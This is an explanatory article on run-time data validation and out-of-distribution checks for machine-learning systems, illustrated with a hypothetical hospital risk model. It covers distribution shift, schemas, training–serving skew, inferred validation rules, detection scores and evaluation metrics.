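# Run-time data checks and consistency checks for AI systems in changing environments

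## What run-time data checks are and what they must catch

A run-time data check, also known as a monitor, is a test that software applies to an AI system while it is in use. It can examine the system's inputs, its outputs or signals inside the model. Developers also test a model before release, but only on data they already have. Once in use, the system receives new data, including readings from faulty sensors, records of people unlike those in the earlier data, and occasionally inputs made to deceive it. A run-time check compares new data with written rules, older data or a second source. If the data fail the check, the system can withhold its answer, fall back on a simpler procedure or alert a person.

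A hypothetical hospital uses a model to score each adult inpatient's risk of deteriorating within the next 24 hours. The model uses vital signs and blood tests and processes 20,000 records a day. (All figures about the hospital are illustrative.) Four things go wrong in one week.

Suppose a new bedside thermometer starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit. A healthy patient's reading arrives as 98.6, but the model was built for Celsius, in which the same reading is 37.0. A rule that rejects any body temperature outside 25 to 45 °C blocks the record immediately. Such rules belong in a schema, a machine-readable list of the expected fields and their permitted values.

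An oxygen sensor slips on a patient's finger and reports a saturation of 84%. A range rule cannot reject that value, because very sick patients do have it. But the sensor also measures pulse, and it shows 48 beats per minute while the heart monitor shows 90. A cross-check, which compares two sources that should agree, catches the fault.

When a hospital puts a six-year-old on an adult ward for lack of space, the model scores the child even though it was trained only on adult data. A heart rate of 110 is normal for a six-year-old but would be a warning sign in a 60-year-old. A rule on age catches this case only if someone entered the age. If the field is blank, a check has to compare the whole record with adult records and find that few of them have a similar combination of heart rate, blood pressure and kidney test results.

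If a laboratory replaces its blood analyser and the new machine reads potassium 0.3 mmol/L higher than the old one, each result is still plausible by itself. A check can detect the shift only by comparing many results from before and after the switch.

### Training, reference data and distributions

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the known outcomes of several hundred thousand past admissions. This does not guarantee good scores for records unlike those in the training data. It therefore matters how often each value, and each combination of values, appears in the data. Statisticians call this pattern the distribution. In the hospital's training records, temperatures cluster around 37 °C, few exceed 40 °C, and a high temperature usually comes with a fast heart rate.

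Nobody can specify the full distribution of patient records, so a check measures how far new records depart from a sample, called the reference data. This sample usually comes from the training set or from a period that the staff trust. If the hospital took it from the month after the analyser change, the shifted potassium values would count as normal.

### What can change

Write X for the input, here a patient's record, and Y for the correct answer, here whether the patient deteriorates. P(X) is then the distribution of the inputs and P(Y) the share of each outcome. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the relation between the two: of the patients with this record, how many deteriorate? DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a software library for examining data, starts from the identity

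P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

and sorts changes by the factor that moves.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for the very old, and many more records come from ninety-year-olds. A patient with a given record has the same risk as before, but the model was trained on few patients of that age.

In a prior probability shift, or label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose that 4% of patients deteriorate, and that a pattern of fever and fast heart rate appears in half of those patients and in a tenth of the rest. Of the patients with the pattern, 17% deteriorate. If the share of deteriorating patients doubles to 8% in a bad winter, the same pattern means a 30% risk. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, P(Y|X) can change even when only the proportions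 of the outcomes change. The shift is only faintly visible in the inputs, where the pattern now appears in 13.2% of records, up from 11.6%.

In a concept shift, or real drift, P(Y|X) changes, while P(X) may stay the same. For example, the hospital might introduce a faster treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients would arrive in the same condition as before, so their records would look the same. If 100 of 500 daily records with a given pattern used to precede a deterioration and only 40 do now, the model will still report a 20% risk when the correct figure is 8%. No check that uses only inputs can detect this change, because the records from before and after the new treatment are statistically alike. Only the outcomes differ, and they arrive later. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a similar case, in which a model that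 learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, proves a version of this limit. If the distribution of the inputs stays exactly the same, no summary of scores computed from them detects the change better than chance. Sanderink also ran the comparison on a public set of small photographs. When the photographs were corrupted, scores pooled over 10,000 of them reached an AUROC of 0.955, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When only the correct labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. The set-up guaranteed this result because the detector's inputs had not changed, so the experiment illustrates the proof more than it tests it.

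The kinds of shift probably occur together more often than not, as *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures. This helps the input checks somewhat. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a detector without correct answers can still pick up a mixed change, in which P(X) and P(Y|X) move at once. But it responds to the movement in P(X), so its alarm doesn't show whether the model's answers have become wrong.

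Changes also differ in cause and pace. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) trace drift, meaning change over time, to the observed process, its environment or the sensors. In the hospital, these causes could be sicker patients, a new admission policy or a new analyser. They call drift abrupt when the distribution switches at one moment, as on the day of the analyser change, and incremental when it shifts slowly, as with an ageing population. In gradual drift, old and new data alternate for a while, as would happen if the wards changed thermometers one by one. In recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as happens every winter. Hinder and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution, while DataEval and many others keep the term for a change in P(Y|X).

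### Operating conditions, familiar data and model scope

Knowing that data can change, designers must still decide what a check should test in each record. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions that different research communities had studied separately. The paper develops them for software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera images, but they also apply to other systems.

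- Is the system within its operating conditions? These are the written description of where, when and on what the system may be used, and engineers call them the operational design domain. The check can draw on sources besides the model's own input, such as the hospital's admissions register. It consists mostly of explicit rules, which makes it the easiest to verify and certify.
- Does the input resemble the reference data? An input that those data would not produce is out-of-distribution. Dario and colleagues want such checks to read only the input and information about it. If a check reads the model's internal signals and finds something odd, nobody can tell whether the input was strange or the model misread an ordinary one.
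- Can this particular model be trusted on the input? If not, the input is out-of-model-scope. A check for this reads what the model produces, either in its intermediate steps or as its answer, so it can finish only after the model has at least begun its work. Engineers judge it by whether it catches wrong answers, however familiar the inputs were.

The answers can differ for the same patient. The six-year-old is outside the operating conditions, whatever score the model gives. An adult with a very rare metabolic disease is inside them but may resemble nobody in the reference data. The model may still score that patient accurately, since models sometimes generalise. A seventy-year-old on beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, passes both checks, and the training data included many such patients. But if the model receives no list of medicines, it may treat a calm pulse as a sign of low risk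 while the patient deteriorates.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model f as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, the set of inputs x on which the model gives the same answer as Ω, an oracle that is always right. A hospital that replaces its model therefore gets a new scope, even if its patients stay the same. The definition fits classification better than risk scores, since a score of 20% is not wrong merely because the patient stayed well. It is also an ideal, because anyone who had Ω would not need the model, so working monitors rely on signs of error, such as low confidence. According to DataEval, these signs fail when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

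The terminology is not settled. Another aviation paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), classifies checks on a model's outputs as out-of-distribution detection. It uses "out-of-model-scope" only for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model's final stage relies. Because usage varies, a buyer would need to ask which signals an "out-of-distribution detector" reads.

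### One record or many

Checks on single records and checks on many records together catch different faults, and DataEval calls both necessary. Suppose 12 children appear in a day's 20,000 records. A rule applied to each record would find all 12, but if the adults average 64 years of age and the children six, the day's average age falls by about 13 days, which no comparison of averages would flag.

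The analyser's shift, by contrast, is visible only across many records. Potassium varies between patients with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.5 mmol/L, so a result of 4.4 where the old machine would have given 4.1 does not stand out. But the average of 20,000 independent results varies by chance with a standard deviation of less than 0.004, so a jump of 0.3 is unmistakable. Real records are less independent because the same patients recur, but the jump is still much larger than chance variation. A single-record check can hold back the child's score before a nurse reads it, whereas a check on many records has to wait for them to accumulate, and its alarm applies to a period or a data feed rather than a particular patient.

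Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built checks on many records for a real model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their data covered 143,049 adults from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. They compared groups of patients without using the outcomes, because hospitals learn outcomes such as death too late to rely on a falling success rate as a warning. Patients under 65 differed from the reference group, and the difference was larger for younger patients. Men and women showed no significant difference.

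Surprisingly, the detector found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. At another hospital, it did find shifts when the number of tests for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer) changed, and the model then did worse for several groups of patients. Such a check may therefore miss a new instrument but catch a change in how often tests are ordered. One possible reason is that the detector compared the outputs of a trained classifier, not the laboratory values, so it would miss a change that hardly affected those outputs. The length of the comparison period also mattered. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

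### What teams monitor in practice

Evidence on everyday practice is thinner, and much of it comes through publications. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a multivocal literature review, meaning that it covers "grey" material such as company blogs, white papers and tool documentation alongside peer-reviewed work. The researchers searched six databases and found 9,147 results, counting only the top 200 from Google. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 322. Following citations added 109, and closer reading cut the total to 136, of which 100 were formal studies and 36 were grey literature. The search ended in early 2025 and excluded large language models and other foundation models, personal blogs, and papers that gave only the technical details of a detection method.

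Model performance and data drift (a change in P(X)) were among the aspects monitored most often. Data drift made up 18% of the monitored aspects in the formal literature and 26% in the grey literature. Data quality and anomalies (rare and unusual inputs) came up moderately often. Nearly half of the studies described monitoring that does not need correct answers at run time. In medicine, monitoring that uses outcomes can be harder when staff treat the patients the model flags, because the treatment changes the outcome that would have shown whether the model was right.

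These counts reflect what people write about, which is not quite the same as what they run. The review relied on how each study described itself, and terms varied between studies. Only about 13% of the studies involved an industrial evaluation or research with practitioners, while 24% had no evaluation beyond a small example or an argument. Nearly 70% of the grey sources, many of them product pages, mentioned no limitations. Declining performance was the most common reason given for monitoring. Data-quality problems accounted for 5% or less, though they include errors that one line of code can catch, such as a thermometer that mistakenly sends Fahrenheit readings.

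## Writing down what valid data looks like

One line of code can reject a Fahrenheit reading once someone has decided which unit the hospital uses and which temperatures to accept. A team records these decisions in a schema. To write it, they turn the operating conditions into measurable limits, list the fields, set rules for them and decide who may change the schema.

### From operating conditions to rules

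Suppose the hospital's operating conditions are "adult inpatients on general wards with recent observations". Software cannot test these terms until someone links each one to a recorded field. "Adult" becomes an age of 18 or more, and "general wards" becomes a list of ward codes. "Recent" might become six hours for vital signs and 24 hours for blood tests. Some conditions have no matching field. For example, the hospital may also exclude patients who receive only end-of-life care. If doctors record that decision in free text, the hospital must either add a field or rely on staff to disregard the score.

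*A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) describes this translation as still largely manual and language models as too unreliable for it so far. It instead proposes sentence templates that an expert fills in and software turns into checks.

The list of fields should include everything the model's code reads, plus any field that only the operating conditions need, such as the ward code. Each field gets a type, a unit where one applies, and either a range or a list of permitted values. Ranges for vital signs should cover any reading a working instrument could take from a living patient. A range based on usual readings would reject readings from the sickest patients, whom the hospital wants the model to find.

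A schema should state whether a single record may lack a field and what share of a day's records may lack it. An overall share can hide a gap in one field. *Data Quality Awareness* (Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, 2024) describes a dataset that is 50% complete although its price field is only 25% complete. Counting missing values also requires knowing how they are recorded. Engineers often fill gaps with valid-looking values to keep later software running, and the filled records then pass the checks (Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*). If the hospital's software enters 37.0 for every missing temperature, a check against the schema will find no gaps.

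A freshness rule limits how old a measurement can be at scoring time. Other rules link fields, such as one requiring diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two readings, to be below systolic pressure. A linking rule can also apply a limit to only some records. In an example from Chen, Phani and Schelter's *PrismaDV* (2026), Deequ, Amazon's open-source library for testing data, requires one column to be at least 99% complete wherever another column exceeds ten. The hospital could similarly require a lactate result, which helps doctors assess sepsis, in 95% of the records that carry a sepsis warning.

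### A short schema and three bad records

The hospital's schema might begin like this. All values are illustrative.

| Field | Type and unit | Permitted values | Share of a day's records that may lack it | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | whole number, years | 18 to 120 | none | not applicable |
| ward | code | 14 listed wards | none | not applicable |
| temperature | decimal, °C | 25 to 45 | 2% | 6 hours |
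| heart_rate | whole number, beats per minute | 20 to 300 | 1% | 6 hours |
| systolic | whole number, mmHg | 30 to 300 | 2% | 6 hours |
| diastolic | whole number, mmHg | 10 to 200 | 2% | 6 hours |
| potassium | decimal, mmol/L | 1.0 to 12.0 | 15% | 24 hours |
| oxygen_support | category | room air, nasal tube, mask, unknown | none | 6 hours |

Two more rules link values to each other. Diastolic pressure must be below systolic, and no measurement may be timestamped later than the time of scoring. In the file the software reads, the temperature row might be `temperature: {type: decimal, unit: Cel, min: 25, max: 45, max_missing: 0.02, max_age_hours: 6}`.

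One record arrives with a potassium of −1 because the laboratory's software sends −1 when a request fails. The range rule rejects it. Another has a systolic pressure of 78 and a diastolic pressure of 124 because a software update swapped the two columns. Both values are within their ranges, so only the linking rule catches the fault. In a third record, the heart rate is a plausible 72, but the reading is nine hours old because the sensor has come loose. The freshness rule catches this if the timestamp gives the time of measurement. If it gave the time of sending instead, the old reading would pass as new.

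A record can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If a nurse swaps the labels on two blood samples, each patient gets a plausible potassium result that belongs to the other. Strict rules can withhold a score from a patient who may badly need one. For example, the schema above would reject the record of an unidentified adult emergency patient because it has no age. The hospital might add a permitted value such as "adult, age unknown".

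The quickest way to stop an alarm is to weaken the rule that triggered it, so it matters who may edit the schema. Biessmann and colleagues at Amazon describe engineers who declare numeric fields as text. Software can store any value as text, so the type check never fails again. Engineers on call do this because a stopped pipeline is an obvious problem, while the harm from a vague type comes later and is hard to measure. The hospital could let the engineer on call suspend a rule for a day and log the reason, but require a clinician and a data engineer to approve any permanent change.

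### How Google's system works

Google's data validation system, which Breck and colleagues described in 2019, applied such rules and also compared training data with live data. Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* (2019) summarises their account. Hundreds of product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day across more than 700 pipelines, the chains of programs that prepare data and train models.

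An outage at Google shows why range rules were not enough. A program that fetched data began to fail for some records and returned the error code −1, which was valid because the field accepted any whole number. The faulty records later became training data, so the model learned −1 as a normal value and its predictions for the affected group got worse. In the hospital's schema, −1 fails only because potassium cannot be negative.

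The system worked in the following order:

1. Software computed summary statistics for each new batch of data, such as how often each field was present and which values it took.
2. From an early batch it inferred a first schema. Engineers then corrected this draft and kept it under version control, as they would source code.
3. Software compared every later batch with the schema and alerted the engineer on call to any deviation. If a new value appeared, the software suggested adding it to the permitted list, and a person decided.
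4. Software logged a sample of the data that the model received in use and compared it with the training data.

The last step is to check for training–serving skew, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Separate programs often prepare the two sets of data and can process them differently. In one Google product, a text field had capitals inside the words in the training data but was all lower case in use, so the model received values that were not in its training data. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model improved.

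When the same record appears in both the training data and the data the model receives in use, software can match the two copies and compare them field by field. For example, a hospital's model might use the number of blood tests ordered during a patient's stay. A program that prepares training data from finished records might include tests ordered after the model scored the patient, while in use the model receives a count of only the tests ordered so far. Both counts are valid whole numbers, so the error shows up only when the two are compared.

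Software can also compare the share of each value across whole batches. Google's teams had trouble interpreting standard statistical distances and setting thresholds for them, so Google chose a simpler one:

d(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of records with value i in the training data, and qᵢ is its share in the live data. The distance is the largest change in any value's share.

Suppose "room air" makes up 70% of the oxygen_support values in the hospital's training data but only 55% in use, because a clean-up program changed blanks to "room air" in the training data while the live system labels them "unknown". The distance is at least |0.70 − 0.55| = 0.15, and exactly 0.15 if "unknown" gains those 15 percentage points and nothing else changes. If "unknown" gains 18 points, three of them from the other categories, the distance is 0.18. The alert also includes the value whose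 share changed most, here "unknown", which gives the engineer a place to start.

A team can set a single limit, such as one percentage point, on how much any value's share of the records may change. But this limit can miss large relative changes in rare values. If a category grows from 0.2% to 0.8% of the hospital's records, the number of patients in it rises from 40 to 160 a day, but its share rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Statistical drift tests, which compare whole distributions, can detect some of these changes.

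A schema cannot prevent another kind of skew, described by Colyer, in which a system's own choices shape its future data. If a model scores 100 videos and users see only the top ten, the other 90 receive no clicks. In the hospital, nurses may measure high-scoring patients more often, and their records will then be more complete in the next training set.

Google also used the schema to test training code. Software generated random records that obeyed the schema and ran a few rounds of training on them. For example, code that took the logarithm of a field the schema allowed to be zero failed in this test, before real data could trigger the error. About 6% of these test runs found a problem, either a wrong assumption in the code or a gap in the schema. Teams usually made few edits to their inferred schemas, and over 30 days they fixed most of the anomalies the system detected. These results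 come from the company that built the system, and they do not show how many faults it missed.

### Hand-written and inferred rules

Few teams can write rules by hand for every column in a table with hundreds of columns, so teams tend to cover only the important ones. Software can infer rules for the rest from a sample of the data, but a sample contains only values that have already occurred. Suppose software takes the lowest and highest potassium results in 1,000 records as the permitted range. If readings are independent and come from an unchanged distribution, the chance that the next one falls outside the range is at most 2 in 1,001. If 20,000 records arrive a day, the check will reject up to 40 genuine results a day on average, all from patients with extreme potassium levels. A clinician who sets the range from medical knowledge avoids this error.

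Amazon's Deequ suggests rules based on a sample of past data. Chen and colleagues use an invented travel company to show what can go wrong when such suggestions are adopted unedited. The first batch of bookings passes the checks, but a program that emails discounts to customers crashes because a completed booking has no email address. The second batch fails the checks because it contains the location "GER" and the guest category 3, both unusual but valid. When the engineers let that batch through, a program that trains a model crashes because of a fault the rules missed. All the revenue figures in the batch are identical, so their standard deviation is zero, and the program divides by it.

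In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) measured false alarms on text columns from Microsoft's production systems. TensorFlow Data Validation, the open-source version of Google's library, raised false alarms on more than 90% of columns, and Deequ on more than 20%. The Google tool lists the text values in the sample and rejects all others, so given dates from March 2019, it would reject 1 April. Song and He used the tools' suggested rules without human review, although Google's documentation strongly advises developers to review and refine them.

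Auto-Validate describes the shape of a value instead, for example three letters, two digits and four digits for "Mar 01 2019". A pattern that includes the word "Mar" is too narrow, while one that accepts any text is useless. To choose between candidates, the method consults about seven million other columns from the same company. For a candidate pattern h and another column D, it computes

impurity = (values in D that do not match h) / (all values in D).

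Suppose a sample contains only morning times, which suggests a pattern ending in "AM". In another column, two of 12 times end in "PM", so the pattern's impurity, the share of values it doesn't match, is 2/12. A pattern that allows any two letters at the end has an impurity of 0. Most machine-generated columns contain one kind of value, so a pattern that fits only part of a column is probably too narrow. The method averages a pattern's impurity over all columns where it matches at least one value, and uses the result as the expected false-alarm rate. It then picks the pattern with the lowest rate among those that have a rate below a set limit and match values in enough columns, for example 100.

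Song and He tested the method on 1,000 randomly chosen columns, inferring a rule from the first 10% of each column's values. A good rule would accept the remaining 90% and reject the other 999 columns, which simulated a feed whose columns had moved. The researchers set aside 429 columns, many containing natural-language text, because no method could find a useful pattern in them. On the other 571, the best version had a precision of 0.96, which means that 96% of its rules raised no false alarm. Its recall was 0.88. Recall was the average share of other columns that a rule rejected, with any rule that raised a false alarm scored as zero. These figures apply to values in the wrong column, and a wrong date in the right format would still pass.

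In a second test, Song and He swapped text columns in the data for 11 public prediction tasks. Auto-Validate detected eight of the swaps and raised no false alarms. But one of the three it missed did the most damage, reducing the model's score by 78%.

They also asked five experienced programmers to write patterns for 20 columns. Two failed completely. The other three averaged 117 seconds per column and a precision of 0.47, while the algorithm took 0.08 seconds and reached a precision of 1.0. Five people are too few for a general conclusion, and writing text patterns is very different from setting a safe range for potassium. The hospital could reasonably infer the format of ward codes and sample numbers and leave the medical limits to clinicians.

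Later work draws on other evidence besides the sample. *Auto-Test* (Chen and He, 2025) learns rules from large collections of tables and applies them to new tables without an expert's help. PrismaDV (Chen, Phani and Schelter) reads the programs that will use the data. It finds the columns that a program uses, uses a language model to list the assumptions in the code, and turns these into rules. On the researchers' own benchmark of 60 tasks, it beat the alternatives by more than 26 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Such a system could find that the hospital's code divides by a blood-test value, but not that the model was trained only on adults, unless a programmer had noted that in the code.

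*Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) demonstrates an interface that lets users edit PrismaDV's assumptions and rules and then regenerate the tests. Commercial tools use language models more narrowly. Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Data Quality Tools*, compared six products using public documentation. Only two of the six, Informatica and Ataccama, used language models to write rules, and none used them to check the data directly. Using language models only to write rules has an advantage for a hospital, because a clinician can read and approve a written rule before it affects any patient.

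### When rules go stale

A correct schema can become outdated. If the hospital opens a fifteenth ward, the schema rejects every patient on it. If the laboratory adopts a new code for "sample damaged", a rule inferred last year treats the code as an error. Inferred rules are especially vulnerable to such changes because they reflect patterns in the data from one period, including accidental ones, and often nobody wrote down a reason for them.

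Staff can spot an overly strict rule in the alarm log when the same value sets off alarms day after day, alarms begin on the date of a planned change, or staff approve nearly every record the rule stops. Chen and colleagues measure failure precision, the share of a rule's failures that coincide with a failure of the program using the data. For example, if a hospital rule fails 50 times in a month and staff trace two of the failures to real faults, its failure precision is 4%. A low figure is a reason to examine the rule, but not proof that it is wrong, because a model can return a bad score without anyone noticing. Too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the real ones.

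Software can keep rules current by updating them from recent data. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, 2023) derives rules from the statistics of a pipeline's earlier runs and reports tests on 2,000 production pipelines at Microsoft. But if a fault lasts long enough, its values enter the history and begin to look normal, as −1 did at Google. The hospital could let software propose updates every month but require a person to explain each change before accepting it.

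### Format checks on outputs

A schema can also describe outputs. The hospital's risk score must be a number between 0 and 1, and it must carry the same patient identifier as the input. These rules catch crashes and mixed-up records, but not a score of 0.08 for a patient whose real risk is 0.40. Biessmann and colleagues warn that ordinary data checks on a model's outputs can miss the effects of unusual or corrupted inputs.

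The gap is wider with language models. Suppose the hospital uses one to draft handover notes as a form with fields for the latest potassium result, current medicines and allergies. A format check can reject a note with a missing field, a word where a number belongs or a medicine that is not on the hospital's list. But if the laboratory reported a potassium of 6.1, which is dangerously high, and the note gives 4.1, the note passes the format check because the value has the right type and unit and is within the allowed range. Software can find this error only by comparing the note with the laboratory record.

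A badly designed format can lead to false answers. If the allergies field must contain an item from a list of known allergens, a note about a patient with no recorded allergies can pass the check only if it includes an invented one. The schema should permit "none known" and "not recorded" as separate values, since a doctor choosing an antibiotic would act differently on each.

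## Judging whether a single input is unlike the training data

A record can satisfy every rule in the schema and still contain a combination of values that was rare in the training data. Suppose systolic pressure among the hospital's patients averages 130 mmHg with a standard deviation of 20, and diastolic pressure averages 75 with a standard deviation of 12. In a record with a pressure of 170 over 51, both values are within their permitted ranges, and each is only two standard deviations from its average. But the combination is unusual because one is high and the other low, and the two pressures usually rise and fall together.

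### Distance from the average record

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the average, allowing for how the values vary together. Write z₁ and z₂ for the number of standard deviations by which each pressure differs from its average, here 2 and −2. Let the correlation ρ between the pressures be 0.8, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they move in lockstep. For two values, the squared distance is

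D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40,

so D is about 6.3. For a patient with 170 over 99, both values are two standard deviations high and the middle term changes sign. D² is then (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, and D is about 2.1.

The gap between the two results comes from the difference z₁ − z₂. Because the pressures tend to rise and fall together, this difference has a standard deviation of only 0.63. In the record with 170 over 51, the difference is 4, which is 6.3 standard deviations. If the pressures followed a bell curve exactly, 11% of patients would lie at a distance of 2.1 or more, and about two in a billion at 6.3 or more. Real patients vary more than that. A leaky aortic valve, for example, raises systolic and lowers diastolic pressure. The distance therefore shows that the record is unusual, but a nurse still has to find out whether the cuff or the patient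 is the cause.

For any number of values, the formula is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average record and Σ, the covariance matrix, contains the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. The check needs reference data but nothing from the model.

The distance check works less well when a record has many fields. With 300 fields that follow a bell curve, the squared distance of an ordinary record averages 300, with a standard deviation of about 24. A record that is odd only in its blood pressure would typically score 338. About 6% of ordinary records score at least that high, so the oddity that stood out among two fields is hard to detect among 300.

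### Scores that read the model

Most research on such scores uses image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. A network processes its input in layers. The numbers that its second-to-last layer produces are called features, φ(x). The last layer turns them into one raw score f_c(x) for each class c, and a formula called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities:

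p(c|x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

The simplest check uses only the model's output and raises an alarm when the highest class probability, max p(c|x), is low. But a low value can mean that an ordinary input is hard to classify. If the hospital's model gives a patient a 50% risk, the highest class probability is 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, even if the training data contained hundreds of similar patients. The check can also miss an unusual input. If the same model gives the six-year-old on the adult ward a 2% risk, the highest class probability is 0.98 and the check raises no alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed the same failure with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs, many of which it classified as trucks with high confidence.

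The energy score uses the raw scores before softmax:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

The check flags inputs with high energy. Suppose the raw scores for two classes are 10 and 2 for one input, and 1 and −7 for a second. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 8 in both cases, so the highest class probability is 0.9997 for both inputs. The energy is −10 for the first input and −1 for the second, so the check can flag the second, whose raw scores are lower overall. The check misses an unusual input that happens to produce a large raw score for some class. It also doesn't help with a model that has a single output, such as a risk score, because the energy then only ranks patients by their risk.

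A check can also apply the Mahalanobis distance to the features. It computes the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, estimates one covariance matrix for all classes, and takes the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data requires access to the inside of the model and to labelled training data. The method fails when the network never learned the features that would separate odd inputs from normal ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The task didn't require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of dogs almost coincided with those of cats, and the method detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

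Useless features also add noise, as the 298 ordinary fields did in the hospital's record. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated normal from odd images, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the odd images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

### Scores that need stored examples or extra models

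A nearest-neighbour check measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest example in the reference data:

r(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖.

A nearest-neighbour check can use the record itself in place of the features. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it works on data that form separate clusters. For example, patients on dialysis have high creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and most others have low creatinine. A value midway between the groups may be close to the overall average but unlike any patient's, and only the nearest-neighbour check would flag it.

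The check needs a store of reference examples in the live system, which for a hospital means more patient data to protect. It raises false alarms for patients with rare diseases, who have few close neighbours. It can also miss a fault that is already in the reference data. If that data contained 50 Fahrenheit records, a new one would be close to its nearest neighbour (k = 1) but far from its hundredth (k = 100), which would be a normal record.

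Developers measure reconstruction error with an autoencoder, a separate network trained on reference data to compress each input into a few numbers and rebuild it. If x̂ is the rebuilt input, the error is ‖x − x̂‖². Suppose the network compresses the two blood pressures to the average of z₁ and z₂, then uses that average for both rebuilt values. The pair (2, 2) has an average of 2, so the network rebuilds it without error. The pair (2, −2) has an average of 0, so the network returns (0, 0) and the squared error is 8. But the network also rebuilds (10, 10) without error, although no living patient would have those values.

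Large networks can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested an image generator trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. When they added noise to pictures of surface textures, which the generator had not seen in training, it often restored them accurately.

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. The models should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on others. If p₁, …, p_M are their predictions and p̄ is the average prediction, the disagreement is

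H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four models all give a patient a 50% risk, both terms equal 1 bit and the disagreement is zero: the case is uncertain, but the models agree about it. If two models give 10% and two give 90%, the average is again 50%, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The disagreement is then 0.53 bits.

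An ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train and run the model. Li and colleagues also point out that, with ever more training data, the plausible models converge and their disagreement vanishes, even on unusual inputs. For example, four models trained only on data from adults may all make the same wrong prediction for a child.

### AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection

Each score becomes an alarm only when someone sets a threshold, a choice that depends on the cost of misses and false alarms. AUROC compares detectors without fixing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen odd input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half:

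AUROC = P(s_odd > s_normal) + ½ P(s_odd = s_normal).

Suppose three normal records score 1, 2 and 4, and two odd ones score 3 and 5. The odd record scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is measured at a fixed threshold. Testers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the odd inputs, then measure the share of normal inputs that also raise an alarm. This rate is abbreviated FPR@95 (false positive rate). But in many papers, the positives are the normal inputs, so FPR@95 is the share of odd inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones, which is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. A buyer should ask which meaning applies.

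Neither measure depends on how rare odd inputs are. If 12 of the hospital's 20,000 daily records belong to children, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it flagged every child's record, only about 1% of the alarms would be for children. The hospital would need a threshold that flags fewer records, and would then miss more odd records than the published rate implies.

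### Benchmark results

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a public benchmark that ran the same ImageNet tests on nearly 40 detection methods. Researchers still use its test sets, though its original scores are now out of date. The benchmark sorts odd images into "far" sets, which differ plainly from the normal classes, and "near" sets, which resemble them. In the hospital example, a newborn's record would be far and a 17-year-old's would be near.

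Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on a strong recent classifier. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Odd images | OpenOOD group | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO (hand-checked images of other classes) | near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
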